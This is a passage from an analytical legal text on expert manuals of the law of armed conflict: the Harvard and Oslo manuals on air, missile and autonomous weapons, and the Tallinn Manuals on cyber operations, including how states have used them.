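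This time the Institute intends to consult states both during the drafting and at the end. Governments are also discussing naval warfare in a series of meetings that the ICRC leads with Egypt and Indonesia. Smit and Thynne, two ICRC legal advisers, explained in October 2025 why these meetings include countries without large navies. Nearly three-quarters of the world's merchant ships fly the flag of a country other than their owner's, and one of the largest container ships has Swiss owners, a Liberian flag, an Indian captain and cargo for many countries. Rules that classify ships as enemy or neutral by their flags do not fit such a ship well. The governments aim to adopt recommendations by the end of 2026, before the experts finish their revision.

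## The Harvard air warfare manual and the Oslo Manual

The San Remo Manual dealt with aircraft only as participants in war at sea. For the rest of air warfare, lawyers still had no code except the unratified 1923 Hague Rules. In 2003 the Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research at Harvard University (HPCR) began work on a successor. The resulting *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) has 175 rules in 24 sections. It also covers missiles, which nobody had conceived of in 1923, as HPCR (2013) pointed out in introducing the published edition.

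Military lawyers usually call this text the Harvard manual, and readers often confuse it with the Oslo Manual of 2020. A smaller group wrote the Oslo Manual with Norwegian money to cover subjects that the Harvard experts had left out or had not treated well enough, including autonomous weapons.

### Making the Harvard manual

Harvard had less to do with the manual than the name suggests. Yoram Dinstein, a professor at Tel Aviv University, initiated and led the project. The Swiss foreign ministry was the main donor, and the experts adopted the rules in Bern. HPCR printed a notice that the text did not necessarily reflect its views or Harvard's.

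Thirty-seven experts took part, and the membership stayed fairly stable, unlike that of the San Remo group. They first met in January 2004, divided the subject into more than twenty topics, and debated a research paper on each in full session, without the mini-rapporteurs used for the San Remo Manual.

Pattyn (2025), a Belgian military lawyer, explains in the presentation *The Manual on International Law applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* that consensus meant no more than two dissenters. Where the experts could find no compromise, they adopted the majority's view and set out the disagreement in the commentary. A smaller team wrote the commentary, for which HPCR alone took responsibility. This team could restore in the commentary text that the full group had cut from a rule to reach agreement, so such passages had less support from the full group than the rules themselves.

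Governments followed the work through the "Alabama process", a series of consultations among states interested in strengthening IHL. Once the experts had a draft, in March 2006, they discussed it with about 25 states and revised it. Attending did not commit a government to the contents. The manual was mainly about wars between states, so governments asked the experts to indicate whether each rule also applied in civil wars. The experts did so, which made the manual more useful. They also left out space warfare at one government's request. Officials can shape a restatement by keeping a subject off the agenda in this way, without readers of the finished text noticing.

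The commentary is more systematic than San Remo's Explanation. For each rule, it gives the source of the wording, whether the drafters considered the rule customary law, and what the experts disagreed about. An officer from a country that is not party to Additional Protocol I can use it to check whether a rule binds that country anyway, which the San Remo paragraphs do not show. The commentary cites treaties and court decisions but no academic writing.

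### Unmanned aircraft

Rule 17(a) reads: "Only military aircraft, including UCAVs, are entitled to engage in attacks." A UCAV, or unmanned combat aerial vehicle, is an unmanned military aircraft that launches a weapon or uses on-board technology to direct one to a target. Under Rule 1(x), an aircraft is military only if the armed forces operate it, it bears the state's military markings, a member of the armed forces commands it, and the crew that controls, mans or preprograms it is under military discipline. In a war between states, an air force may therefore attack an enemy depot with an armed drone, but a civilian intelligence agency with an identical drone may not.

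The older definition of a military aircraft assumed a crew, so someone could have argued that a drone did not qualify because it had none. The experts decided that the crew must be under military discipline but need not be on board.

The word "preprogrammed" also covers aircraft that nobody steers after launch. In a second talk on the same day in December 2025, Pattyn collected the Harvard commentary's passages on such aircraft. An autonomous drone may attack if its sensors and programs can tell military objectives from civilian objects, and combatants from civilians. Under Rule 39, "The obligation to take feasible precautions in attack applies equally to UAV/UCAV operations" (a UAV is an unarmed drone). The rule repeats a general duty, but the commentary adds that the sensors and the target-identifying program must perform comparably to those of a manned or remotely piloted aircraft.

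No treaty contains that standard. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do whatever is feasible, so an air force with sensors far better than a pilot's eyes might have to do more than match the pilot. A program could also be better than a pilot at recognising a tank but worse at noticing that its crew is trying to surrender, and the word "comparable" does not specify how to weigh one ability against the other. The standard is a sensible proposal for testing a weapon, but the drafters wrote it as something the attacker "must" meet.

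The commentary on Rule 1(x) also requires that an autonomous drone be programmed by people under regular armed forces control to count as a military aircraft. This condition is outdated because armed forces now buy much of their software from companies. Read literally, it would bar a drone from combat if civilian engineers wrote its targeting program. The condition makes more sense if "programming" means setting up the particular mission, but the commentary does not specify this.

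Pattyn concludes that the manual is largely "future-proof" because its rules do not depend on particular technologies. Rule 7, for example, subjects any weapon that the manual does not mention to the general principles of the law. Pattyn would revise the text only to reflect a new treaty or new custom. That is consistent with a restatement's purpose, but an officer who wants to know how a principle applies to AI will often find only the principle itself.

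### Who used the Harvard manual

Most of the evidence concerns training. Members of the drafting committee supplied most of the instructors for AMPLE, a programme that held sixteen courses. Switzerland paid for three years of it and Norway for a fourth. The Swiss defence department then published Melzer and Boothby's *Law of Air and Missile Warfare*, a handbook for military instructors. It contains model lectures, slides and exercises for a course of about four days, and students need no legal training. The sixth lecture covers new technologies.

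Melzer and Boothby tell instructors to explain that the manual is not a treaty and does not bind anyone. They also call it a compilation of customary rules considered binding on every party to a conflict. Both statements are defensible, since custom binds even when unwritten, but after four days a pilot may well remember only that the rules are binding.

Denmark has gone further than using the Harvard manual for training. Schmitt reported for the Lieber Institute in 2024 that the Danish military manual cites it repeatedly. This is the best evidence that states are using the manual, though citing it does not commit Denmark to all 175 rules.

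The only evidence that the manual was used in combat is an anecdote. When asked whether the newly published manual had helped, an officer who had served in the air operations centre during the 2011 Libya campaign answered, "It was our bible." The story comes from someone who had worked on the manual, and it does not identify which rules the staff consulted or whether any attack changed because of them.

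### From Harvard to Oslo

By the end of the sixteen courses, the AMPLE instructors had concluded that the Harvard manual needed updating. Dinstein and Dahl (2020), in *Oslo Manual on Select Topics of the Law of Armed Conflict*, give three reasons. The Harvard experts had left out some topics altogether, such as space warfare and autonomous weapons. Some of their compromises, for instance on the natural environment, were unsatisfactory. Later events had also shown that certain issues, such as the safety of airliners near a war, needed closer attention. The first reason is slightly overstated for autonomous weapons, because the Harvard commentary discusses autonomous drones, although the black-letter rules did not use the term.

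The instructors also knew that their students no longer wanted to learn only what the law required of their side. These officers asked when they might personally be prosecuted for planning or approving an attack, so the Oslo Manual has a section on international criminal law.

The Norwegian defence ministry's funding was too small to reconvene everyone from the Harvard project, so the organisers dropped the idea of an update and wrote a new text with 15 experts. Dinstein was academic director, and Arne Willy Dahl, a retired judge advocate general of the Norwegian armed forces, managed the project. The group included Heintschel von Heinegg, who later joined the Newport group. Among the members whose institutions the manual lists, all but Dinstein worked in Europe or North America, including four in Norway.

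The Oslo Manual's experts met from December 2015 to June 2017 and adopted their rules by consensus. No government had been represented in the group, so they consulted governments, but only afterwards, at meetings in Washington in October 2017 and The Hague in December. They also approached the ICRC and considered written comments in 2018. Dinstein and Dahl report that the substantive changes mostly acknowledged disagreement among states, which made it harder to draw conclusions about customary law. The experts also added introductory notes to the sections most affected. The late consultation was still worthwhile because it removed some overconfident claims, but the experts had already chosen the topics and agreed on the rules, so officials had less reason to regard the manual as partly theirs.

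### The Oslo rules on remote and autonomous weapons

Section III of the Oslo Manual contains ten rules on these weapons (36 to 45). In the introductory note, the experts write that the technologies "are either novel or have yet to emerge" and that neither treaties nor custom deals with them explicitly. The experts mainly aimed to explain the legal issues, which is less than a restatement usually claims to do. The first five rules are definitions "for the purposes of this Manual".

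Rule 36 defines a remotely piloted aircraft as one that a human operator controls from somewhere else over a communication link. The definition covers aircraft of any size, from a Global Hawk with a wingspan of 116 feet to an experimental craft weighing 19 grams. Under the commentary, such an aircraft may attack in a war between states only if it meets the conditions for a military aircraft. The experts thought that disposable models might one day appear, and these have since become common in the war in Ukraine. The definition fits them, but it is less clear whether they need military markings. The commentary exempts aircraft that are too small to carry markings, and a footnote leaves open whether states will keep applying the marking rules to small drones. The definition applies whether or not the software on board can learn, because a person flies the aircraft.

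Rules 37 and 38 divide up the weapons that most people call autonomous. Suppose a drone circles over a battlefield, compares its camera images with stored images of tanks, and dives on the first match. Under Rule 37 it is "highly automated", because it finds and attacks targets without further human input but within limits that its algorithms impose. Rule 38 reserves the word "autonomous" for a system "programmed to apply human-like reasoning" when it determines whether something is a target and whether, how and when to attack it. According to the commentary, such systems "are not known to exist".

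Under the US Defense Department's definition, which the Oslo commentary quotes, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The ICRC (2026) uses a similar definition and reports that armed forces are loosening the limits on where, and against what, they use these weapons. The tank-hunting drone is autonomous under both definitions but not under the Oslo Manual's. A government that quoted Rule 38 could therefore truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while its army used weapons that meet the other two definitions.

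The practical harm is limited because Rule 41 applies the same law to both categories. But "human-like reasoning" is also hard to test. Under the commentary, the machine's decisions should resemble a person's, although its logic may differ. Software trained on thousands of photographs may reach the same decisions as a soldier without doing anything the soldier would call reasoning, and Rule 38 does not settle how to classify it.

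One of the 15 experts, Johansen, publicly criticised this way of talking. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image* (2018) argues that describing weapons in human terms makes people expect behaviour that the machines will not show in the near future, which helps neither our relationship with machines nor the assessment of their legality. Johansen prefers to define autonomy as a system's technical ability to adapt to changed circumstances and therefore to find and attack targets without human intervention. The Oslo commentary also mentions adaptation, but as a consequence of human-like reasoning.

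Neither rule deals with software that keeps learning after the army has received it. The experts foresaw a weapon that adapts to events during a mission, but a weapon can do that with a program that never changes. The commentary on Rule 37 lists the fusion of data for presentation to a pilot or other operator among the functions that engineers can automate. This describes an AI decision-support system fairly well, but the experts mentioned it only to show that many weapons contain automated functions without being autonomous.

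Rule 39 defines two ways of keeping a person involved. In a "man-in-the-loop system", the operator decides whether to fire. In a "man-on-the-loop system", the machine can act by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. Whether the law requires either is the most disputed question in the field. The experts write in the commentary that the law of war "contains no specific requirement" that a person be in or on the loop, as long as the highly automated or autonomous weapon can be used in accordance with the rules on targeting.

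Johansen agrees that no rule forbids autonomous weapons as such, but holds that a human must be somewhere in the loop when they are used in attacks. Suppose an air force wants control of the sky. A computer may be better than any officer at estimating how likely a bomb is to destroy a particular radar. But how much the radar matters compared with an airfield depends on the aim of the operation, and the law leaves this to what a reasonable commander would conclude. Johansen therefore argues that machines cannot replace commanders in making this assessment, though a commander may make it well before the weapon fires.

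The two positions are closer than they look, because the Oslo experts define the loop narrowly, as the process that ends in firing. A commander who sends the tank-hunting drone over an empty desert for twenty minutes has weighed the risk to civilians in advance, and both sides could accept that. They disagree about a weapon that patrols a town for days and must weigh that risk itself. The Oslo experts would allow this if the machine could do it properly. Johansen's view is the more persuasive reading of the existing rules on precautions, because they address "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and a machine cannot bear a legal duty. But no court has decided the point. The Oslo commentary should have recorded Johansen's view, as the Harvard drafters recorded differing views when their experts disagreed.

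The most useful passage under Rule 39 concerns workload. An attacker may be failing to take feasible precautions if one person supervises too many weapons to monitor them properly, unless something else in the system makes up for it. The same reasoning would apply to an officer who approves a computer's recommended targets at one every few seconds, though the experts did not discuss that case. Such an officer meets the definition of a "man in the loop", because a person decides on firing and the definition does not require that person to think about the recommendation first.

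Rule 40 defines a swarm as a group of aircraft or other vehicles that coordinate with one another autonomously to perform military tasks. The definition applies regardless of how the vehicles learned to coordinate. The experts said it was unclear what swarms might lead to and did not discuss the question further.

Rule 41 provides that attacks with any of these systems are subject to the applicable law, "in particular distinction, proportionality and the obligation to take feasible precautions". The rule repeats a general duty, but its commentary is more specific and departs from the Harvard commentary, which requires an autonomous drone to be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. Under the Oslo commentary, the weapon may not need that ability if the attacker confines it to a time and place where everyone present is certainly a lawful target, as in the desert example, though few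 battlefields are so empty. Elsewhere, the weapon would have to determine whether the target was lawful and whether attacking it was lawful in the circumstances. The Oslo version is closer to existing law, which regulates the attack as a whole and does not prescribe what a weapon must be able to do.

The Oslo Manual is more cautious than the Harvard manual about legal reviews of new weapons. Harvard Rule 9 obliges all states to assess the legality of weapons before fielding them. Under Oslo Rule 42, states that have joined Additional Protocol I "must" do this for the systems in Section III, from study and development to adoption, while other states "should" do it when they acquire one. In the section on cyber operations, the Oslo experts explained that they had written "should" in one rule because state practice was too thin to support "must", and they seem to have used the word for the same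 reason here. The Washington consultation may have influenced this wording, since the United States has not joined the Protocol.

According to the commentary, the reviewer should ask whether the weapon's design and intended use allow the attacker to follow the targeting rules, not whether it will comply on a particular occasion. This test works for a weapon that stays the same, but if a system changes its own behaviour with new data, the version in the field may differ from the one the lawyers approved. The commentary on Rule 42 does not mention this problem. The United Kingdom asked in its *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (2022), a paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, whether machine learning makes a new review and authorisation necessary.

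Rule 43 holds states responsible for unlawful operations with these weapons that are attributable to them, including any by members of their armed forces. This general rule of state responsibility applies equally to a weapon that learns, because a state cannot blame the software for what its forces have done.

Individual responsibility is less clear. Rule 44 repeats a general duty, under which everyone involved in an operation answers for their own part in it. For remotely piloted aircraft, the commentary lists the operator, the technicians, the planners, the commander, the legal advisers, the people who loaded the data and "those who prepared the software". Someone who builds a system that only recommends targets seems to belong on this list too. Negligence is likely to bring military discipline, while gross negligence, recklessness or intent may be criminal. But the experts concede that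 it is unclear who will be criminally responsible for a specific act of an autonomous or highly automated weapon.

Rule 45 is the most original of the ten. A person who takes control of one of these weapons becomes responsible for its later use, depending on how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who seizes an enemy drone and sends it into a market is responsible for the deaths, and if the hacker is acting for a state, so is the state. If the hacker only interferes with the drone, and it foreseeably begins to strike indiscriminately, there is likely a breach of the duties of care in Additional Protocol I, according to the commentary. If two sides are fighting over the controls when the drone crashes into a house, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. The rule applies old principles to a new situation, and the result for the seized drone is convincing. The experts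 did not discuss someone who corrupts a weapon's training data months before its launch.

The next section of the Oslo Manual covers unmanned vessels. The San Remo and Newport groups disagree about whether a boat without a crew can be a warship, and the Oslo experts called that question unsettled and avoided it. Rule 52 allows unmanned craft to attack if the armed forces operate them, they bear military markings, and people under military discipline control or deploy them. According to the commentary, a craft's status does not depend on whether civilians programmed its software. This is a better answer than the condition in the Harvard commentary, although the Oslo experts gave it only for vessels.

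### Little sign of official use

No government is known to have cited the Oslo Manual on autonomy in a UN submission or military manual. Governments may have used it in unpublished legal advice, and a court may have mentioned it, but there is no public sign that any state has adopted its definitions or its view on human involvement. Schmitt's survey for the Lieber Institute names governments that rely on the San Remo, Harvard and Tallinn manuals, but none that rely on the Oslo Manual.

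In the same 2022 paper, the United Kingdom proposed that governments commission a manual on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. It cited as models the Tallinn Manual, the San Remo Manual and the Montreux Document, a text on private military companies. It did not name the Oslo Manual, although that was the only one of the expert manuals then in print with a section on these weapons, and William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force officer, had helped to draft it. Pattyn's slides on whether the Harvard manual can deal with AI do not mention the Oslo Manual, its successor, either.

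Some of the Oslo experts' views match what governments have since drafted. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a working draft from the UN talks, includes a statement that IHL imposes obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, "not on machines". The Oslo experts had made the same point about weapon systems. Nothing shows that the negotiators took it from them, and they had no need to, since the treaties had only ever addressed states and people.

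## How the Tallinn Manuals applied existing law to cyber operations

The Tallinn Manual, which the United Kingdom named as a model in 2022, is probably the best known of the modern expert manuals. In 2007, according to iTnews' *Military researchers publish cyber warfare manual*, large-scale online attacks from Russia hit Estonia's government, financial institutions and media. NATO accredited the CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn, in 2008, and in 2009 the centre invited a group of experts to write a manual on the law of cyber warfare.

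No treaty dealt with cyber warfare, governments kept most of their cyber operations secret, and few had said publicly what they thought the law required. The experts therefore took rules that governments had made for soldiers, ships and bombs and asked how each applied to cyber operations.

### Two groups and two editions

The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013) lists about twenty experts, including two technical specialists. All of the experts worked in Europe, North America or Australia, and some had helped to write the Canadian, German, British and American military manuals, which the group consulted regularly. Under Schmitt's direction, the group held eight three-day sessions in Tallinn between 2010 and 2012 and adopted 95 rules.

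These rules dealt mainly with when a state may use force and how it must fight once a war has begun. They left out most hacking, and probably the attacks on Estonia, since the experts thought an operation causing only a temporary denial of service was unlikely to count as a use of force. In 2013 the centre therefore started a second project on the law of peacetime, which led to *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (2017), also edited by Schmitt. The new edition replaced the first edition's short opening rules on sovereignty, jurisdiction and state responsibility with much fuller ones, and added human rights, diplomatic law and several other subjects.

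Eric Jensen, an American law professor who belonged to both groups, explains in *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* that the organisers responded to criticism of the first group by recruiting more widely for the second, which had members from China, Japan, Thailand and Belarus. Governments had avoided close involvement in the first edition. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to three meetings in The Hague to comment on drafts in confidence. More than fifty states took part, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and some sent written comments that led the experts to change the text.

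The 2017 edition is the work of two groups. The first approved the revised rules on force and war, and the second wrote the rules on peacetime, which the first did not vet. The phrase "the Experts" in the commentary therefore refers to different groups in different parts of the book. Rule 4, on sovereignty, comes from the second group. Rules 69 and 92, on the use of force and on attacks, come from the first, and Jensen says the new edition changed the first group's text only slightly.

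The book is also uneven. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, points out that about half of its more than 600 pages deal with the law of war and only 30 with human rights. The rules on war are detailed, while the main human rights rule provides only that people have the same rights in their cyber activities as elsewhere. The essay warns that government lawyers may mistake this vagueness for freedom to act. It acknowledges that human rights law may be less settled here than the law of war, but also suggests that a project prompted by a cyberattack was always likely to give more attention to war.

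### How the experts recorded disagreement

The group adopted a black-letter rule only if every expert accepted it, whereas the Harvard group had allowed two dissenters. Observers, including the ICRC, joined the discussions but could not vote. In his introduction to the first edition, Schmitt explained that where there was too little treaty law or practice to show exactly what the law was, the experts "crafted the Rules broadly". In such cases, they agreed that a principle applied to cyberspace and left its exact scope to the commentary.

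The experts aimed to include every reasonable position in the commentary, including those from governments or outsiders, and to mark how much support each had. According to Jensen, "the majority" and "a minority" have their ordinary meanings, "some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority, and "a few" normally means one person or sometimes two. The phrase "acknowledged a view" means that none of the experts held it.

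This improved on the San Remo Manual, because a legal adviser who wants to rely on a position can see whether most of the group agreed with it. But the labels reflect only the experts' views, and a majority among twenty specialists from fairly few countries does not show that most states agree.

Schmitt admitted in the 2013 introduction that it would be "an exaggeration" to claim that every assertion in the Manual was an incontrovertible restatement of the law. The 2017 introduction omits this caveat and, less accurately, calls the book an "objective restatement of the *lex lata*", though it still describes state practice as mostly classified and official legal statements as sparse.

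### When a cyber operation is a use of force

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other and preserves a state's right to defend itself if an "armed attack" occurs, but it defines neither "force" nor "armed attack". In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from less serious uses of force, such as a "mere frontier incident", by their "scale and effects". It did not explain how large the scale or how grave the effects had to be.

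The Tallinn experts applied this test to armed attacks by cyber means, as the court had applied it to conventional ones. In Rule 69 they also applied it to the lower threshold of a use of force, which a cyber operation meets if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would meet it. The court had not used the test for that purpose, so Rule 69 extends it by analogy. The extension is sensible because the court had already held that the choice of weapon does not matter. If bombing a dam and drowning the village below is a use of force, then causing the same flood by opening the floodgates with malware is also a use of force.

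The analogy works when a cyber operation has the same effects as a bomb. The experts agreed that an operation that injures or kills people or damages property is a use of force, apart from trivial cases, and that one that causes only inconvenience never is. For cases in between, they listed eight factors to consider, which Schmitt had first proposed in a 1999 article.

Suppose one state's intelligence service stops all card payments in another country for a week. The operation is severe because payments are a critical national interest, though nobody is hurt. Its effects are immediate and direct, and the banks can measure them by counting failed payments. It is invasive if the banks' systems were well protected, and the state's involvement is clear. However, it has no military character, and economic pressure is generally lawful, a factor the experts called "presumptive legality". Five or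 six factors therefore favour calling the operation a use of force and two weigh against it, with no formula for combining them. The experts wrote only that "some may categorize" an operation that cripples an economy as a use of force.

The experts also stressed that the factors are a way of predicting how other states will react, not legal criteria. Such a prediction can help a minister decide whether to approve an operation, but it does not restate the law, because the law does not yet settle the question. The prediction was also hard to make in 2013, when few governments had stated a view.

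A victim state's options depend on whether the operation is an armed attack or a lesser use of force. Most of the experts thought that a state may not use force in response to a lesser use of force, but may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state stop. A minority thought that countermeasures could themselves involve force. Some lawyers, including many in the US government, see no gap between the two thresholds, so they think any unlawful use of force permits self-defence. The experts agreed that a victim may count related smaller incidents together when judging whether it has suffered an armed attack, if the same attacker, or attackers acting together, carried them out.

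### Whether an intrusion breaches sovereignty

Most hacking falls well short of a use of force. For example, a foreign intelligence service may enter a ministry's network, examine it and perhaps leave software behind. Rule 4 of Tallinn Manual 2.0 prohibits states from carrying out cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. All the experts accepted the rule, which was easy because it does not specify which operations violate sovereignty.

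Schmitt and Liis Vihul, the Manual's managing editor, set out the experts' reasoning in *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace*. An operation can violate sovereignty by infringing a state's territorial integrity or, even without damage, by interfering with functions that belong only to governments. The experts agreed that an operation infringes territorial integrity if it causes physical damage, injury, or a loss of function that requires equipment to be repaired or replaced. Below that level, some experts found no violation, and the others could not agree on where to draw the line.

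Whether an operation violates sovereignty can also depend on how the software is delivered. According to the commentary, an agent who enters another country and plugs an infected USB stick into a computer there violates its sovereignty, because the agent is on its territory. If the agent sends the same software from home, with the same minor effects, there is no agreed answer. The distinction is strange from the computer owner's point of view, but it follows from older law, which has always treated the presence of foreign agents as a breach.

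Two American lawyers, Gary Corn of US Cyber Command and Robert Taylor, formerly of the Pentagon, rejected the rule itself. They argued that sovereignty is a principle underlying more specific prohibitions, such as those on the use of force and on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and not a separate rule that a state can break. Because states spy on each other constantly and the law treats foreign aircraft, ships and satellites differently from one another, they thought that states had yet to decide how sovereignty applies to computer networks.

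Schmitt and Vihul replied that the differences prove there is a general rule against states entering each other's territory. They argued that states agreed to let ships pass through foreign coastal waters and satellites pass overhead as exceptions to that rule, and would not have needed the exceptions without it. Schmitt and Vihul also cited the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which the International Court of Justice held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in its waters, and a 1999 Pentagon assessment that assumed cyber intrusions could also violate sovereignty.

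Schmitt and Vihul have the better argument on the general rule. States regard brief Russian flights through Estonian airspace as unlawful, even though the aircraft have not used force or coerced anyone. But software sent from abroad is not present in a country in the same sense as an aircraft, so applying the rule to remote operations is an analogy, and the experts could not agree how far it went. Schmitt and Vihul add that the states at the Hague meetings raised no meaningful objection to Rule 4. This silence is fairly weak evidence, because governments often say nothing in confidential meetings about drafts that do not bind them.

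Although the experts adopted Rule 4 by consensus, Jensen's article suggests that they agreed less than it seems. Jensen argued in the year the manual was published that the principle of sovereignty adjusts to each domain, and that state practice so far did not rule out activities on another country's infrastructure that do not interfere with its governmental functions. This view is much closer to Corn and Taylor's than to Schmitt's. The CCDCOE's own guide to a hypothetical attack on a hospital, *Scenario 20*, still describes the threshold for remote operations as unsettled.

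The Tallinn experts went further than governments on a related duty. Under Rule 6, a state "must" exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm other states. Jensen notes that a UN group of government experts had been willing to say only that states "should" do this. Older international law supported the Tallinn group's position, but the black-letter rule does not mention that governments had considered the same duty for cyberspace and chosen the weaker word.

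### What counts as an attack

During a war, the duties that apply to an operation depend largely on whether it is an "attack", which Additional Protocol I limits to acts of violence. Lawyers have long accepted that releasing a chemical agent is an attack, although it involves no violence in the ordinary sense. The same is true of malware's lack of ordinary violence, so the experts looked at the consequences. Rule 92 defines a cyber attack as a cyber operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects.

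The Tallinn Manual's definition of a cyber attack applied settled law to cyber operations, and the experts agreed on it unanimously. An operation can be an attack even if the harm occurs outside the computer itself, as when hackers alter the controls of an electricity grid and cause a fire. The experts extended "injury" to serious illness and severe mental suffering, and excluded trivial damage.

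The experts spent much longer on the word "damage". Suppose malware disables a power grid's control system without physically destroying anything. Some experts thought this was not damage. The majority thought it was if engineers had to replace the control system or vital parts of it. Those in the majority disagreed about whether it was also damage if reinstalling the operating system would make the system work again. A few counted any loss of usability as damage, even if engineers only needed to restore data.

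The majority's test stays close to the text, because a machine that needs new parts is damaged in the ordinary sense. But it has odd results, since a city may be without electricity for just as long whether engineers have to replace parts or reinstall software, and the attacker may not know in advance which repair will be needed. The test is therefore better seen as a cautious extension of the law than as a restatement.

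The experts also considered whether data can be an "object", since the law protects "civilian objects" from attack. The majority thought not, because data is intangible and the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol describes an object as something "visible and tangible". A minority replied that an army could then delete extremely valuable civilian data without breaking the rules on targeting, although the Protocol is meant to give civilians general protection. They thought the severity of the loss mattered more than whether the thing lost was physical. The majority regarded this as a view of what the law should be (*lex ferenda*).

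Both sides had serious arguments, and the experts could only describe the disagreement on this point. Rain Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, arranges the possible readings on a scale, from one that requires the operation itself to be violent to one that covers the corruption or destruction of data. Nobody publicly supports the first reading.

### One hospital under each reading

Suppose malware deletes a hospital's patient records during a war. The servers and their operating systems keep running, and the staff have recent printouts, so nobody expects a patient to be harmed. The table shows what each reading implies. Each row counts as an attack everything that the rows above it do, plus something more.

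| What counts as an attack | Support among the Tallinn experts | Is deleting the records an attack? | Duties of the side that deletes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, injury or physical damage | All, as a minimum | No | Respect for medical services; constant care to spare civilians |
| Lost function that requires new parts | The majority | No | The same |
| Lost function that requires a reinstalled operating system | Part of that majority | No | The same |
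| Lost function that requires restored data | A few | Yes, if the records system is now unusable | The same, plus distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack |
| Destruction of data in itself | A minority | Yes | The same, plus distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack |

A cyber operation can be unlawful even if it is not an attack. The rules on medical services, now Rules 131 and 132, protect patient data needed for treatment from alteration or deletion, "regardless of whether such acts amount to a cyber attack". The duty to respect medical services has always covered more than attacks. The experts gave the example of falsifying a medical helicopter's satellite navigation data to misdirect it. On this point the Manual restates existing law, and the ICRC later reached the same conclusion about hospitals.

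The protection covers only data that is essential for running the hospital or treating patients, so old research files may fall outside it. Rule 132 also provides that medical data may not be "made the object of attack". This wording is awkward because most of the experts did not think data could be an object.

If there are no printouts and the attacker can foresee that doctors will give patients the wrong drugs, the deletion is an attack under every reading, because foreseeable injury counts even if it occurs far from the server. If the malware also wipes the operating systems, the operation is an attack according to the experts who counted the need to reinstall an operating system as damage.

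If the hospital's records are in the same data centre as an army's command system, hackers who destroy the army's servers might also destroy the records. The duty to respect medical services may not protect them, since the experts thought it did not cover incidental effects. Destroying the servers is an attack on a military objective, so the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm. The lost records count as damage if data is an object. Otherwise, they count only if patients will suffer or civilian equipment will break.

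The readings differ most when the data belongs to an institution with no special protection, such as a land registry. Under the three narrower readings, an army could delete every property title in the enemy's country while leaving the computers running. It would still have to take constant care to spare civilians and avoid collective punishment, but the Tallinn experts think the principle of distinction restricts only attacks. Biggio and Kastelic hold instead that every military operation must be directed at a military objective. Under the broadest reading, the deletion would be an unlawful attack on a civilian object. The same disagreement applies to tampering with an AI system's training data.

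### Tallinn 3.0

In 2021 the CCDCOE began a five-year project to produce a third edition, again with Schmitt as director. The centre opened an online tool through which experts anywhere can suggest changes to the 2017 rules and commentary. The editors also plan to draw on state practice, governments' official statements, the work of international organisations and scholarship. The text will remain a non-binding restatement.

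Drafting appears to be under way. In June 2025 the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice announced in *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* that two of its lawyers had contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes. *Marko Milanovic*, Just Security's profile of the Reading law professor and co-general editor, calls the project "ongoing". The five years are almost over, and the centre does not appear to have announced a publication date.

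The new group has much more evidence of what governments think than its predecessors had, because many states have published national positions on how international law applies to cyber operations. Liivoja argues that these count at least as *opinio juris* and as an aid to interpreting treaties. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states with published positions, fewer than one in five UN members. Experts who generalise from these positions will be describing the views of only the states that published them.

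The positions also partly depend on the earlier Manuals. In the compilation in the CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, the Netherlands cites Rule 92 on the meaning of an attack, while France explicitly departs from the Manual's definition. A government that adopts a Tallinn rule strengthens it as law. But if the editors then cite that government as evidence that the rule was already correct, they are partly relying on their own earlier work. France's disagreement is better evidence of an independent view.

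In 2013 the majority treated the claim that data is an object as a proposal for new law. Liivoja reports that several states have since adopted it as their reading of the existing law. The editors' hardest decision may be whether that is enough support to stop treating it as a minority view.

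## What states did with the Tallinn Manuals

The third edition's editors have dozens of national positions to work from. Very few existed when the second edition appeared in 2017, so anyone who wanted to know whether governments accepted the Tallinn rules had to infer it from their conduct. *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018) is the best-known attempt to do this, and its results were not encouraging for the experts who wrote the rules.

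### Eleven incidents

Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany, two Israeli lawyers, picked eleven cyber operations from after the first Manual came out in 2013. They compared what the governments involved said and did with what one would expect under the Tallinn rules.

In 2014 hackers wiped Sony Pictures' computers and published its private emails shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. The US government publicly blamed North Korea. President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism", a term with no meaning in international law, and ordered sanctions. The government could have tried to argue that wiping a company's computers on American soil violated American sovereignty, but it did not. In 2016 Russian hackers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee, and the emails appeared online during the presidential campaign. Obama expelled 35 Russian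 officials and accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior". He did not cite a legal rule, and diplomats often use "norms" for standards that are not legally binding.

Governments can respond with sanctions and expulsions without settling any legal question, because these measures are unfriendly but ordinarily lawful, whether or not the other side has broken the law. A state needs a legal argument only if it wants to go further, for instance by taking countermeasures.

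Efrony and Shany concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the Tallinn rules, and that states differed in how much they wanted legal certainty in cyberspace. They described a "policy of optionality", in which governments keep the choice of whether to treat the law as relevant. But they also concluded that governments increasingly needed to respond to cyberattacks together, which might make them look more favourably on the rules.

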